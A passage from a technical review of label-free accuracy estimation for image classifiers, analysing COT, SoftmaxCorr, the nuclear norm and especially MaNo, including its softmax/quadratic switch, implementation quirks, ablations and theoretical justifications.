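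If the class proportions change between source and target, the guaranteed minimum falls by the distance between the two sets of proportions. COT can then also overestimate the error. Suppose all four images belong to the first class and the network correctly assigns them to it with probability 1. With a uniform reference, COT gives half of them the wrong label and estimates an accuracy of 50%. Lu and colleagues prove no upper bound on COT, though they found that it overestimates the error much less often than it underestimates it.

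A variant from the same paper, COTT, counts the images whose cost is at or above a threshold instead of averaging the costs. As with ATC, the threshold comes from labelled source data. COTT is meant to reduce the influence of confident mistakes, whose near-zero costs pull the average down.

### Comparing the class correlations with a target

SoftmaxCorr comes from Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking Across Diverse Test Conditions?*, who designed it to rank different networks on one test set. It uses the matrix $C = P^\top P/n$, whose entries add up to one. When every prediction is certain, only the diagonal is non-zero, and it contains the predicted class shares. The ideal is therefore a diagonal matrix $R$ with the reference distribution $r$ on its diagonal, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two:

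$$\mathrm{SoftmaxCorr} = \frac{\sum_{j}C_{jj}\,r_j}{\|C\|_F\,\|R\|_F}.$$

The score is 1 when every prediction is made with full confidence and the predicted class shares match the reference shares, and 0 when the network assigns every image with full confidence to a class whose reference share is zero.

Tu and colleagues obtain $r$ from a large vision-language model, which can classify images from the class names alone. They run it on the same test images and use only the average of its probabilities, not its predictions for individual images. The score therefore doesn't assume balanced classes, but it depends on how well the vision-language model estimates the class shares. When they computed the score from logits instead of probabilities, they found no clear correlation with accuracy, perhaps because different networks have logits in very different ranges.

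With a uniform reference, the formula depends only on the singular values of $P$:

$$\mathrm{SoftmaxCorr} = \frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sqrt{K\sum_i\sigma_i^4}}.$$

SoftmaxCorr is a ratio that measures how equal the singular values are, so multiplying them all by the same number changes the nuclear norm but not SoftmaxCorr.

### Collapsed and uniform predictions

The table gives the values for the four sets of predictions from the previous section, with four images, two classes and a uniform reference.

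| Predictions | Class entropy | CTD | IM | 1 − COT | SoftmaxCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, two in each class | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| Certain, three in one class and one in the other | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Certain, all in one class | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Uniform | 0.69 | 0 to 0.5, depending on ties | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Class entropy is the same for the uniform predictions as for the certain and balanced ones, so it needs a confidence term. IM, COT and SoftmaxCorr give those two cases different values, but each gives the collapsed and uniform matrices the same value. The nuclear norm is higher for the collapsed matrix (0.707) than for the uniform one (0.5).

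The tie occurs because all the rows within each matrix are identical, so the network's output doesn't depend on the image. Whenever that happens, IM is zero and, with a uniform reference, SoftmaxCorr is $1/\sqrt K$ and 1 − COT is $1/K$, whatever the shared row contains. If such a network always breaks ties in the same way, it assigns every image to the same class, so its accuracy on a balanced test set is $1/K$, the same as 1 − COT. The nuclear norm still varies between $1/K$ and $1/\sqrt K$ depending on how certain the shared row is, although that certainty has no bearing on accuracy. The difference between these two values is large with two classes, but it should matter little with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where both are close to zero.

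The scores also differ in how they depend on the way a network divides probability among the classes it doesn't predict. Suppose a network predicts 1,000 classes equally often and always with a confidence of 0.6. In one case, it divides the remaining 0.4 equally among the other 999 classes. In the other, the classes form 500 look-alike pairs, and the whole 0.4 goes to the partner of the predicted class. If the network is calibrated, its accuracy is 60% in both cases, and both 1 − COT and the nuclear norm are exactly 0.6. SoftmaxCorr is 0.998 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. It is close to 1 in the first case because each of the nearly one million off-diagonal entries of $C$ is tiny. IM rises from 50% of its maximum in the first case to 90% in the second, because a prediction split between two classes has much lower entropy than one spread over a thousand. IM and SoftmaxCorr can therefore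 change when a distribution shift changes which classes a network confuses, even if its accuracy stays the same.

### Accuracies and scores that need a line

Of these scores, only COT and COTT are meant to be read directly as an error rate, and Lu and colleagues judge them by their absolute difference from the true error. These estimates still depend on calibration. When the images' predicted labels exactly match the supply, 1 − COT equals average confidence and is just as overconfident. Lu and colleagues therefore first rescale the logits using labelled source data. Their procedure for COT thus needs source labels, as ATC and DoC do, whereas IM needs none.

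IM, SoftmaxCorr and the nuclear norm need a fitted line to convert them into an accuracy estimate. Tu and colleagues propose linear regression for estimating one network's accuracy on several test sets. A straight line only approximates the relationship between score and accuracy. In the earlier example, the network is certain of every answer but uses only a quarter of the classes, so its accuracy is at most 25%. With 1,000 classes and a uniform reference, its 1 − COT is 0.25, its SoftmaxCorr is 0.5 and its IM is still at 80% of the maximum.

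## How does MaNo turn logits into an Lp norm?

The nuclear norm, IM and COT start from softmax probabilities, whereas MaNo, the score of Xie and colleagues, starts from the logits. It applies softmax only when the predictions on the test set are far enough from uniform. Otherwise it replaces softmax's exponential with a quadratic formula. The rest of the method is a plain entrywise norm, so most of MaNo's unusual features and difficulties come from the choice between the two formulas.

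### From logits to score

MaNo has five steps:

1. Run the network on all $n$ test images and keep the logits $z_{ij}$.
2. Compute the softmax probabilities $p_{ij}$ and from them one statistic for the whole test set:
$$\Phi = -\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log p_{ij}.$$
3. Compare $\Phi$ with a threshold $\eta = 5$ and choose a function $v$ for every image in the set:
$$v(z) = \begin{cases} e^{z} & \text{if } \Phi > \eta,\\ 1+z+\tfrac{z^2}{2} & \text{if } \Phi \le \eta.\end{cases}$$
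4. Apply $v$ to every logit and divide by the row's total, which gives the normalised logits $q_{ij} = v(z_{ij})/\sum_l v(z_{il})$.
5. Take the entrywise norm and divide it by the $p$-th root of $nK$:
$$S = \left(\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K} q_{ij}^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The exponent $p$ is 4 in all of the main experiments. Steps 2 to 4 make up softrun, which is identical to softmax when it uses the exponential. The quadratic consists of the first three terms of the exponential's Taylor series. For the quadratic, Xie and colleagues note in a footnote that they also subtract the smallest $v$ in each row from all the others in that row before step 4.

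For an image with logits (4, 1, 0), the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the quadratic gives 13, 2.5 and 1. Subtracting the minimum turns the quadratic values into 12, 1.5 and 0.

| Normalisation | First class | Second class | Third class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | 0.711 |
| Quadratic | 0.788 | 0.152 | 0.061 | 0.599 |
| Quadratic, minimum subtracted | 0.889 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.675 |

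If the test set contained only this image, $\Phi$ would be 2.40. MaNo would therefore use the last row and return 0.675.

In a 2025 blog post, Alice Devilder and Sibylle Degos published an implementation of Xie and colleagues' method that differs from these steps in two ways. It computes the norm for each batch of images and averages the results, which gives a slightly lower value than one norm over the whole set. It also runs the network in training mode, where a ResNet's batch-normalisation layers rescale their inputs using the current batch. An image's logits therefore depend on the other images in its batch and can differ from those the network produces in use.

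### The range of the score

Xie and colleagues note that $S$ lies between 0 and 1 and describe it as standardised for the size of the test set and the number of classes. The true range is narrower and depends on $K$. Each row of normalised logits adds up to one. The sum of its $p$-th powers is 1 if the row is one-hot and $K^{1-p}$ if it is uniform, and always lies between these values. Averaging over the rows, dividing by $K$ and taking the root gives

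$$\frac{1}{K} \;\le\; S \;\le\; K^{-1/p}.$$

With $p = 4$, a network that is certain of every answer scores 0.562 on ten classes and 0.178 on 1,000 classes. This doesn't matter when one network is tested on many sets, or many networks on one set, because the number of classes, $K$, stays the same. But a MaNo value of 0.17 can't be interpreted without knowing $K$, and a line fitted for one classification task doesn't apply to another. Multiplying the score by $K^{1/p}$ would at least make the maximum 1 for every task.

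The size of the test set is less of a problem, because $S^p$ is an average over the rows. A random subset gives roughly the same score as the whole set, as long as $\Phi$ stays on the same side of the threshold. The nuclear norm, by contrast, falls when there are few images per class.

On the softmax branch the score is closely tied to confidence. A row's $p$-th powers add up to at least the $p$-th power of its largest entry, and the average of $p$-th powers is at least the $p$-th power of the average. Hence

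$$S \;\ge\; K^{-1/p}\,\mathrm{AC}.$$

This gives a check on published values. On their conference poster, Xie and colleagues plot results for a ResNet18, a small image network, on one of the BREEDS subpopulation-shift benchmarks. Average confidence runs from about 0.6 to 0.9, and MaNo from 0.14 to 0.17. The benchmark is labelled Entity-18 on the poster but Entity-13 in the caption of a similar plot in the paper. With either 13 or 18 classes, softmax and $p=4$ couldn't give a score below about 0.29 at these confidences. An output layer with 1,000 columns would fit the plotted values. The quadratic branch might also fit them, although the paper reports that MaNo uses the softmax branch for subpopulation shifts.

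### A matrix norm that ignores the columns

At $p = 2$ with softmax, MaNo is the Frobenius norm divided by $\sqrt{nK}$. Cui and colleagues used the Frobenius norm as a measure of confidence alone. When there are at least as many images as classes, the nuclear norm is divided by the same quantity, so the two scores are directly comparable. They are equal if every prediction is certain and falls in the same class, but only the nuclear norm score rises if the certain predictions spread over more classes.

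The same holds at $p = 4$. In the earlier example with four images and three classes, MaNo with softmax gives 0.59 both before and after the swap in the third row, which moves all the predictions into the first class, whereas the nuclear norm falls from 0.67 to 0.55. Switching to the quadratic doesn't help, because step 5 adds up the entries of a row without regard to their columns. $\Phi$ is also an average over rows. MaNo uses the whole output matrix but has no term for dispersity, so in this respect it is more like average confidence than like the nuclear norm.

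A larger exponent gives confident predictions more weight. If we ignore the smaller entries, a row whose largest entry is 0.9 counts about three times as much as one whose largest entry is 0.5 when $p = 2$, and about ten times as much when $p = 4$.

### Why a quadratic, and what it does to the logits

Xie and colleagues replace the exponential with a quadratic because the exponential magnifies errors in the logits. Suppose the logit of the predicted class should be 10 but the network outputs 12. The exponential grows by a factor of 7.4, while the quadratic grows from 61 to 85, a factor of only 1.4. An inflated logit therefore adds less to the score. At a logit of 10, the exponential is about 22,000 and the quadratic is 61, so the quadratic is better described as a different normalisation than as an approximation of softmax. It lacks two properties that softmax has.

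The first is that a larger logit always gets a larger weight. The quadratic breaks this because it equals $\tfrac12(z+1)^2+\tfrac12$, which is lowest at $z=-1$ and rises in both directions. For the logits (5, 0, −10) it gives 18.5, 1 and 41. After the subtraction and the division, the weights are 0.30, 0 and 0.70, so the least likely class gets the most weight. Softmax gives the first class 0.993. An image with these logits has a $\Phi$ of 6.67, so the quadratic would apply to it only in a test set where other images bring the average below 5. The logits (2, 0, −5) have a $\Phi$ of 3.13, which is already below 5. Their weights are 0.35, 0 and 0.65, while softmax gives the first class 0.88.

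If the largest logit is $M$, any class with a logit below $-2-M$ gets more weight than the predicted class. The final score depends on how concentrated the weights are, not on which class has the most. With the logits (5, 0, −10), an almost certain prediction contributes about a quarter of what it would under softmax. If the last logit fell further, the contribution would rise again.

Softmax also stays the same when one adds a constant to all the logits of an image. The usual training loss uses softmax, so it doesn't depend on this constant either, but the quadratic does. Subtracting 4 from the logits (4, 1, 0) gives (0, −3, −4), for which the quadratic is 1, 2.5 and 5. The weights become 0, 0.27 and 0.73, so the first class has no weight, although softmax still gives it 0.936. Two networks with identical probabilities can therefore have different MaNo scores.

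This same shift occurs in skada, a Python library for domain adaptation that includes MaNo. Its code for $\Phi$ first subtracts each row's largest logit, a standard step to prevent numerical overflow, but overwrites the original logits. The quadratic is then applied to logits whose largest value is always zero, so every class whose logit is more than two below the largest gets more weight than the predicted class. For the logits (4, 1, 0), the score is 0.555 instead of 0.675. Users can avoid this by setting the threshold to zero, which always selects softmax. For models other than neural networks, the library skips softrun and takes the L4 norm of the predicted probabilities.

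MaNo subtracts the minimum to prevent negative weights, which can arise if one keeps four terms of the Taylor series. With three terms the subtraction isn't necessary, because the quadratic is never below 0.5. With two classes, it leaves zero for the class with the smaller logit, so the other class gets a weight of 1 however close the two logits were. Barring exact ties, every row is then one-hot and the score is $2^{-1/4} = 0.841$ on any test set, regardless of accuracy. This happens unless the network's two logits differ by about 10 on average, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.99995. None of the benchmarks in the paper has two classes, but many medical classifiers do.

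### The switch depends on the number of classes

The statistic $\Phi$ is meant to be large when the predictions are far from uniform. Writing $u$ for the uniform distribution over the $K$ classes, one can split it into two parts:

$$\Phi = \log K + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p_i).$$

The second part is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution and the rows, which is never negative, so $\Phi$ is at least $\log K$. Since $\log 149$ is just above 5, any test set with 149 or more classes has a $\Phi$ above 5, and MaNo uses softmax even if every prediction is uniform.

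With fewer classes, the same threshold corresponds to very different levels of confidence. The table shows the confidence at which $\Phi$ reaches 5 if every prediction has the same confidence and the remaining probability is split evenly among the other classes. An uneven split makes $\Phi$ larger, so the switch happens at a lower confidence. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet each show the same classes in several styles, such as photographs and drawings.

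| Test sets | Classes | Smallest possible Φ | Confidence at which Φ = 5 | Range of the score, p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.143 to 0.615 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.97 | 0.100 to 0.562 |
| Office-Home | 65 | 4.17 | 0.60 | 0.015 to 0.352 |
| DomainNet | 345 | 5.84 | always above 5 | 0.003 to 0.232 |
| RxRx1 | 1,139 | 7.04 | always above 5 | 0.001 to 0.172 |

This conflicts with the paper's own results. Xie and colleagues report a $\Phi$ of at most 5 under natural shift, where their four benchmarks are PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet and RxRx1. The paper's formula cannot give a value that low for DomainNet or RxRx1. The poster may explain the conflict, because it defines $\Phi$ as the divergence without $\log K$. Under that definition, both benchmarks could well fall below 5. The two definitions lead to different normalisations for the same data, so reproducing the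 results requires knowing which one Xie and colleagues used. skada follows the paper's formula and would use softmax on both benchmarks.

Xie and colleagues noticed that $\Phi$ depends on the number of classes. They drew random logits between −5 and 5 for 100,000 simulated networks and found that, beyond about 25 classes, $\Phi$ was above 5 for at least 99% of them. For logits like these, $\Phi$ is close to $\log K + 2.7$, so the growth they saw is just the $\log K$ term. For future work, they suggest making $\eta$ depend on the number of classes. The poster's definition would remove the floor without that change.

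The value 5 has little theoretical support. Xie and colleagues cite Chebyshev's inequality, by which a random quantity lies more than $\eta$ standard deviations from its mean with probability at most $1/\eta^2$, or 4% for $\eta = 5$. But softrun compares $\Phi$ itself with 5, not its distance from the mean in standard deviations. The two would match if the mean were 0 and the standard deviation 1. The mean can't be 0, because $\Phi$ is at least $\log K$. Xie and colleagues say they don't claim the choice is optimal, and they call the criterion "somehow heuristic".

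An appendix gives an inequality that is supposed to connect $\Phi$ with the network's mistakes:

$$\xi + U + H \;\le\; \Phi + \log\!\left(e+\tfrac1K\right).$$

Here $\xi$ is the average probability that the network fails to give to the correct class, $U$ is the average divergence from the decomposition above, and $H$ is the average entropy of the rows. Since $\Phi = \log K + U$, the $U$ on both sides cancels and leaves

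$$\xi + H \;\le\; \log K + \log\!\left(e+\tfrac1K\right).$$

The inequality holds for any predictions, right or wrong, because no probability exceeds 1 and no row's entropy exceeds $\log K$, so we can't use it to determine whether a high $\Phi$ goes with few mistakes.

The remaining argument is informal. Softmax is safe when a network is confident and mostly right. If the network is unconfident and often wrong, the quadratic's flatter weights correctly keep the score low. When a test set mixes the two cases, Xie and colleagues prefer the quadratic as the more cautious choice. They think a network is unlikely to be unconfident but accurate, and they accept that no normalisation can fix the estimate for one that is confident and mostly wrong. Because $\Phi$ measures only confidence, softrun cannot detect this last case and applies softmax to it.

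The switch between formulas is also abrupt. For the logits (4, 1, 0), one formula gives a score of 0.711 and the other gives 0.675, a gap of about 8% of the full range for three classes, even though the predictions are the same. If a network's test sets lie on both sides of the threshold, some of its scores come from each formula, and a line fitted to them would mix two scales.

### What the ablations support

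Xie and colleagues varied each part of the method in turn, using a ResNet18. On five datasets, R² changed only slightly as the exponent $p$ went from 2 to 5, so the scaled Frobenius norm ($p=2$) would probably have worked about as well as the L4 norm. The score is uninformative at $p=1$, where it equals $1/K$ for any predictions, and nearly so for very large $p$, where it approaches the largest entry in the matrix, which is close to 1 on almost any large test set.

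The MaNo paper also varies the number of Taylor terms. Three terms worked best on average, but using more, which brings the formula closer to softmax, helped on Office-Home and RxRx1, while using fewer helped on PACS and Office-31. The paper's main text places RxRx1 on the quadratic branch, but this ablation suggests that the exponential suits it better.

The threshold $\eta$ matters far more than the exponent. The table shows R² between MaNo and accuracy for the values of $\eta$ that Xie and colleagues tried.

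| Test sets | η = 0, 1 or 3 | η = 5 | η = 7 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Office-Home | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.777 |
| PACS | 0.541 | 0.827 | 0.827 |

At $\eta = 0$ the method always uses softmax. As $\eta$ rises, it evidently switches to the quadratic somewhere between 3 and 5 on PACS, where results improve a great deal, and between 5 and 7 on Office-Home, where they get worse. Of the values tested, only 5 suits both benchmarks, and Xie and colleagues then use both, among others, to compare MaNo with other methods. Picking the threshold this way indirectly uses the labels of the evaluation data. The evidence is also thin, because each of the two benchmarks seems to supply only twelve test sets. Their rank correlations are values that a ranking of twelve produces, and training on each of four styles in turn and testing on the other three would give twelve.

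If these results rest on the paper's formula for $\Phi$, the switch may be separating the two benchmarks by number of classes rather than by confidence. Subtracting $\log K$ leaves an average divergence of about 1.1 to 3.1 for PACS, which has seven classes, and 0.8 to 2.8 for Office-Home, which has 65. These ranges almost coincide, so predictions on Office-Home could be no further from uniform than those on PACS, and softrun would still treat the two benchmarks differently because of their class counts.

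Softrun doesn't have to go with the L4 norm. Xie and colleagues also combined it with average confidence and with the nuclear norm, and report these R² values:

| Score | PACS, softmax | PACS, softrun | Office-Home, softmax | Office-Home, softrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.594 | 0.574 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| MaNo | 0.541 | 0.827 | 0.929 | 0.926 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.609 | 0.851 | 0.692 | 0.826 |

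On PACS, MaNo's lead over the nuclear norm comes entirely from the normalisation. With softmax, MaNo's L4 norm does worse than both the nuclear norm and average confidence. When both norms use softrun, the nuclear norm is slightly ahead. Softrun's quadratic doesn't improve average confidence on this dataset.

The Office-Home columns are harder to accept because the threshold test puts Office-Home on the softmax branch at $\eta=5$, where softrun and softmax are the same function. Softrun should therefore leave all three scores unchanged. MaNo barely changes, but the nuclear norm rises from 0.692 to 0.826. Xie and colleagues attribute this to softrun's effect on a "poorly-calibrated" benchmark, although elsewhere in the paper they use Office-Home as their example of good calibration. The gain must have some other cause, perhaps a different threshold or a different scaling of the logits in the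 two runs.

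## Does theory explain why these scores follow accuracy?

Suppose a programming error attaches the class names to a network's outputs in the wrong order, so that no class keeps its own name. If the network was right on every image, its accuracy falls from 100% to zero. The nuclear norm stays the same, as in the earlier example with two swapped columns, and so does MaNo, because it adds up the same entries in a different order. Average confidence, negative entropy and information maximisation don't change either, nor do COT and SoftmaxCorr with a uniform reference.

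Even a score that depended on the order of the columns couldn't determine accuracy from the prediction matrix alone. If the true labels change while the matrix stays the same, accuracy can change, but every function of the matrix keeps the same value. Any explanation of why these scores follow accuracy must therefore assume something about how the labels relate to the images.

### One matrix, several accuracies

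Garg and colleagues made this precise for methods that also have labelled source data. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the permitted kinds would narrow it down to a single value. They proved that, without further assumptions, target accuracy is identifiable only if the labelled source data and the unlabelled target inputs together determine how likely each label is for each target input. Two well-known assumptions about the shift are enough for that:

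- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, but a given input has the same label probabilities as before. The target inputs must also be of kinds that occur in the source.
- Label shift: the classes become more or less common, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. The classes must also differ enough for the target inputs to reveal their new proportions.

The two assumptions can fit the same data but imply different accuracies. For example, suppose an X-ray classifier reports illness whenever it finds a certain shadow. At the first hospital, half the patients are ill, and the shadow appears in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. At a second hospital, 84% of the X-rays show the shadow.

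Under label shift, a larger share of the second hospital's patients are ill. The figure of 84% implies that 90% of them are, so the classifier's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 88%. Under covariate shift, the shadow is more common, but patients with and without it are as likely to be ill as they were at the first hospital. There, 75% of patients with the shadow were ill and 87.5% of those without it were healthy, so the accuracy is 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875, or 77%. The X-rays and the classifier's outputs are the same in both cases, so every score is too. If neither assumption holds, the accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

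*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves a similar limit for classifiers that output a set of possible labels, which must contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Without labelled target data, no method can guarantee this probability for every possible target unless the sets are so large as to be useless. The proof uses a target in which each label is drawn at random from all $K$ classes, whatever the input. A set of $m$ classes then contains the right label with probability $m/K$, so with 1,000 classes the sets must contain 900 on average to reach 90%. On this target, any classifier has an expected accuracy of $1/K$, even if its predictions are confident and evenly spread.

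*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) argues that additional unlabelled points can't remove the need for labelled ones, even when there is no shift. If two ways of labelling the world agree on every training example, a learning algorithm produces the same classifier in both cases. Its outputs on unlabelled points are therefore the same too, although its accuracy may differ. Labels make it possible to estimate accuracy without any assumption about the shift. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,050 randomly chosen and labelled target images give an estimate within three percentage points of any classifier's true accuracy with 95% probability.

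The nuclear norm and MaNo don't use source data, so they can't take advantage of covariate shift or label shift as a method with source labels could. In practice, users convert the score to an accuracy with a line fitted on labelled test sets. Applying that line to a new test set means assuming that the new shift changes score and accuracy together, as the earlier shifts did.

### MaNo and the distance to a boundary

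Xie and colleagues try to explain why such a relationship should hold. A network's last layer computes an image's logit for class $j$ as $z_{ij} = w_j^\top h_i$, where $h_i$ is the vector of the image's internal features and $w_j$ is the weight vector for that class. The points where $w_j^\top h = 0$ form a hyperplane, and the distance from $h_i$ to it is $|z_{ij}|/\|w_j\|$. Xie and colleagues treat this hyperplane as the decision boundary of class $j$ and conclude that an image with large logits lies far from the boundaries.

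That isn't where a network with several classes changes its prediction. It switches between classes $j$ and $l$ where their two logits are equal, which is where $(w_j - w_l)^\top h = 0$. The distance to this boundary is

$$\frac{|z_{ij}-z_{il}|}{\|w_j-w_l\|}.$$

An image with logits 10 and 9.9 for two classes can be far from both of the hyperplanes that Xie and colleagues describe and still be close to a tie. They also suggest that normalising the weight vectors can make logits proportional to distance. But if the vectors have different lengths, dividing each logit by $\|w_j\|$ can change which class has the largest value.

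Softmax partly repairs the argument, because the ratio of two probabilities, $p_{ij}/p_{il} = e^{z_{ij}-z_{il}}$, depends on the logit difference that matters for the prediction. MaNo's quadratic formula lacks this property, so the geometric argument is weakest for the branch that Xie and colleagues introduced for difficult shifts.

Xie and colleagues connect distance from a decision boundary to accuracy using the low-density separation assumption from Chapelle and Zien's *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation* (2005), which states that the best boundaries run through regions with few data points. If the images of each class form a dense cluster with sparse space between clusters, a good boundary passes through that space and most images are far from it. Xie and colleagues add the empirical observation that misclassified images tend to be closer to a boundary than correctly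 classified ones.

Chapelle and Zien studied semi-supervised learning, in which an algorithm trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones from the same distribution. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is different. A network's boundaries come from the source data, and the assumption doesn't imply that they are still good for the target data.

Also, even if good boundaries always lie in sparse regions, a boundary in a sparse region may be a bad one. An appendix to the MaNo paper gives the example of a network trained on the Latin alphabet and then tested on Cyrillic. The Cyrillic letters В, Н, Р and С look like Latin letters but stand for the sounds v, n, r and s. They lie in dense clusters far from every boundary, so if the task is to name the sound, the network gets all four wrong with high confidence.

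Xie and colleagues warn of another case, in which a method adapts a network to unlabelled target images by making its predictions on them more confident. This moves the images away from the boundaries whether or not the predictions are right. For the same reason, the nuclear norm would be a questionable measure of accuracy for a network trained to maximise it on those images.

### How much damage a biased logit does

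Xie and colleagues then consider how far a shift can distort the logits. For one image, they write the network's logits as $z^* + \varepsilon$, where $z^*$ are the ideal logits, whose softmax gives the true label probabilities $\pi$, and $\varepsilon$ is the prediction bias. Let $\hat p$ be the softmax of the network's actual logits. Their Proposition 3.1 limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

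$$0 \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat p) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\left(\max_l \varepsilon_l-\varepsilon_k\right).$$

The proof is short. Substituting both softmax formulas gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat p) = \log\sum_{j}\pi_j e^{\varepsilon_j}-\sum_k \pi_k\varepsilon_k,$$

and the first term can't exceed the largest $\varepsilon_l$, because the $\pi_j$ add up to one. A bias that is the same for all classes does no harm, since the bound is then zero.

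For an image with true probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), adding 2 to the first logit changes the network's probabilities to about (0.92, 0.06, 0.02). The divergence is 0.38 and the bound is 0.8. The network still predicts the first class, which is right 60% of the time, but its confidence is 92%. Adding 2 to the third logit instead gives about (0.37, 0.18, 0.45). The network now predicts the third class, which is right 10% of the time, with a confidence of 45%. The divergence is 0.29, lower than in the first case, although the prediction is much less likely to be right.

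The proposition has no consequences until something limits $\varepsilon$, because any logits can be written as ideal logits plus a bias. Xie and colleagues say that methods based on logits assume a reasonably small bias that doesn't seriously disturb the ranking of the classes. This is a strong assumption, because if the bias never changed which class ranked first, the network would always predict the most likely label, and no classifier could be more accurate on the target. Its accuracy could then fall only because the target images were more ambiguous than the source images. That may describe heavy noise or blur reasonably well, but not a network that has learned photographs and fails to recognise a clear drawing.

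Combined with Pinsker's inequality, the proposition gives a guarantee for average confidence, a simpler score than MaNo. The inequality implies that no probability in $\hat p$ differs from the same entry of $\pi$ by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If the divergence is at most 0.005 for every image, average confidence is within five percentage points of the expected accuracy. Checking this condition requires the true label probabilities on the target, and the argument gives no reason to prefer an $L_4$ norm to an average.

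### The Tsallis identity

Xie and colleagues' main theorem connects MaNo to the Tsallis entropy, a measure of uncertainty that the physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed in 1988. For a row $q_i$ of normalised logits and an exponent $p > 1$, they define it as

$$H_p(q_i) = \frac{1}{p(p-1)}\left(1-\sum_{j=1}^{K}q_{ij}^{\,p}\right).$$

It is zero when one class has all the weight and largest when every class has the same weight. As $p$ approaches 1 it becomes the usual Shannon entropy, and at $p = 2$ it is the Gini index, which some algorithms for building decision trees use to choose their splits. The theorem follows from the definition of the score in three lines:

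$$\begin{aligned}
S^p &= \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}q_{ij}^{\,p}\\
&= \frac1K-\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\sum_{j=1}^{K}q_{ij}^{\,p}\right)\\
&= \frac1K-\frac{p(p-1)}{K}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H_p(q_i).
\end{aligned}$$

With $p = 4$, the MaNo score to the fourth power is $1/K$ minus $12/K$ times the average entropy. The score therefore falls as the network's predictions become less certain.

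Xie and colleagues present the theorem as support for a positive correlation between MaNo and accuracy. Their argument also needs the claim that a less certain network is less accurate, which is what needs explaining. The identity holds algebraically for every matrix whose rows add up to one. When the class names are mixed up as at the start of this section, both sides of the equation keep their values while accuracy drops to zero.

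The theorem is more informative about what kind of score MaNo is. Once the choice between softmax and the quadratic is fixed, MaNo is an increasing function of an average over images, where each image's value doesn't depend on the others. If two test sets of equal size are merged, $S^p$ for the combined set is the mean of the two separate values. The nuclear norm doesn't have this property. If a network assigns two images to the first of two classes with full certainty and two others to the second, each pair alone has a nuclear norm score of 0.71, but the four images together score 1. MaNo with softmax is 0.84 for each pair and for all four together.

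In their 2025 benchmark, Deng and colleagues accordingly class MaNo as a measure of confidence, along with average confidence, negative entropy, ATC, DoC and a score based on the average energy of the logits. They class the nuclear norm as a score that combines confidence and dispersity, along with COT, SoftmaxCorr and information maximisation.

### A ceiling from the nuclear norm

Because the nuclear norm depends on how predictions spread over the classes, one can prove a little more about it, provided that the test set is balanced and the predictions are certain. Let $h_j$ be the share of images that the network assigns to class $j$, and suppose there are at least as many images as classes. Accuracy can't exceed 1 − CTD, which is the first sum below, and the smaller of two numbers never exceeds the square root of their product. Hence

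$$\mathrm{Acc}\;\le\;\sum_{j=1}^{K}\min\!\left(h_j,\tfrac1K\right)\;\le\;\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sqrt{\frac{h_j}{K}}\;=\;s,$$

where the last step uses the earlier formula for one-hot rows. On a balanced test set, a network that is certain of every answer can't be more accurate than its nuclear norm score.

The result holds approximately when predictions are nearly certain. If $\delta$ is the root-mean-square distance between the rows and their one-hot versions, replacing the matrix with its one-hot version changes the score by at most $\delta$, so accuracy is at most $s + \delta$. When every prediction has a confidence of 0.95, $\delta$ is at most about 0.07.

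This ceiling explains why a severe collapse must lower both the score and the accuracy. The ceiling is weaker for milder collapses. For example, when predictions split three to one between two classes, accuracy is at most 75% but the score is 0.966.

The assumption of a balanced target is essential, and it rules out label shift away from equal class sizes. Here again, a guarantee about accuracy requires an assumption about the shift. MaNo can't have a similar ceiling below 1, even with its maximum rescaled to 1, because it has the same value whenever all predictions are fully certain.

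### Two arguments for MaNo's switch

Xie and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for the switch between softmax and the quadratic. One is their Proposition E.1, the inequality between $\Phi$ and the network's mistakes. Once the confidence term cancels, this inequality holds for any predictions. Confidence alone is enough to make $\Phi$ high, although they read the inequality as implying that $\Phi$ is high when a network is confident and makes few mistakes.

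The other argument uses Chebyshev's inequality. Xie and colleagues choose $\eta = 5$ because it keeps the bound $1/\eta^2$ below 5%. A 10% target would have allowed $\eta = 3.2$, and a 1% target would have required $\eta = 10$. The choice of percentage matters because the results on PACS and Office-Home depend heavily on the threshold.

A deeper problem is that Chebyshev's inequality applies to test sets drawn at random from one distribution, while the switch has to separate distributions on which the network is reliable from those on which it is not. Within one distribution, $\Phi$ hardly varies between test sets, because it is an average over images. If its value for single images has a standard deviation of 2, the standard deviation for sets of 10,000 images is 0.02. The inequality therefore gives no information about where to set the switch's threshold.

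The 2025 benchmark by Deng and colleagues keeps the threshold at 5 but, like the MaNo poster, leaves $\log K$ out of the statistic. With ten classes and the remaining probability spread evenly over the other nine, this moves the switch from a confidence of about 0.97 to about 0.997.

### What calibration would add

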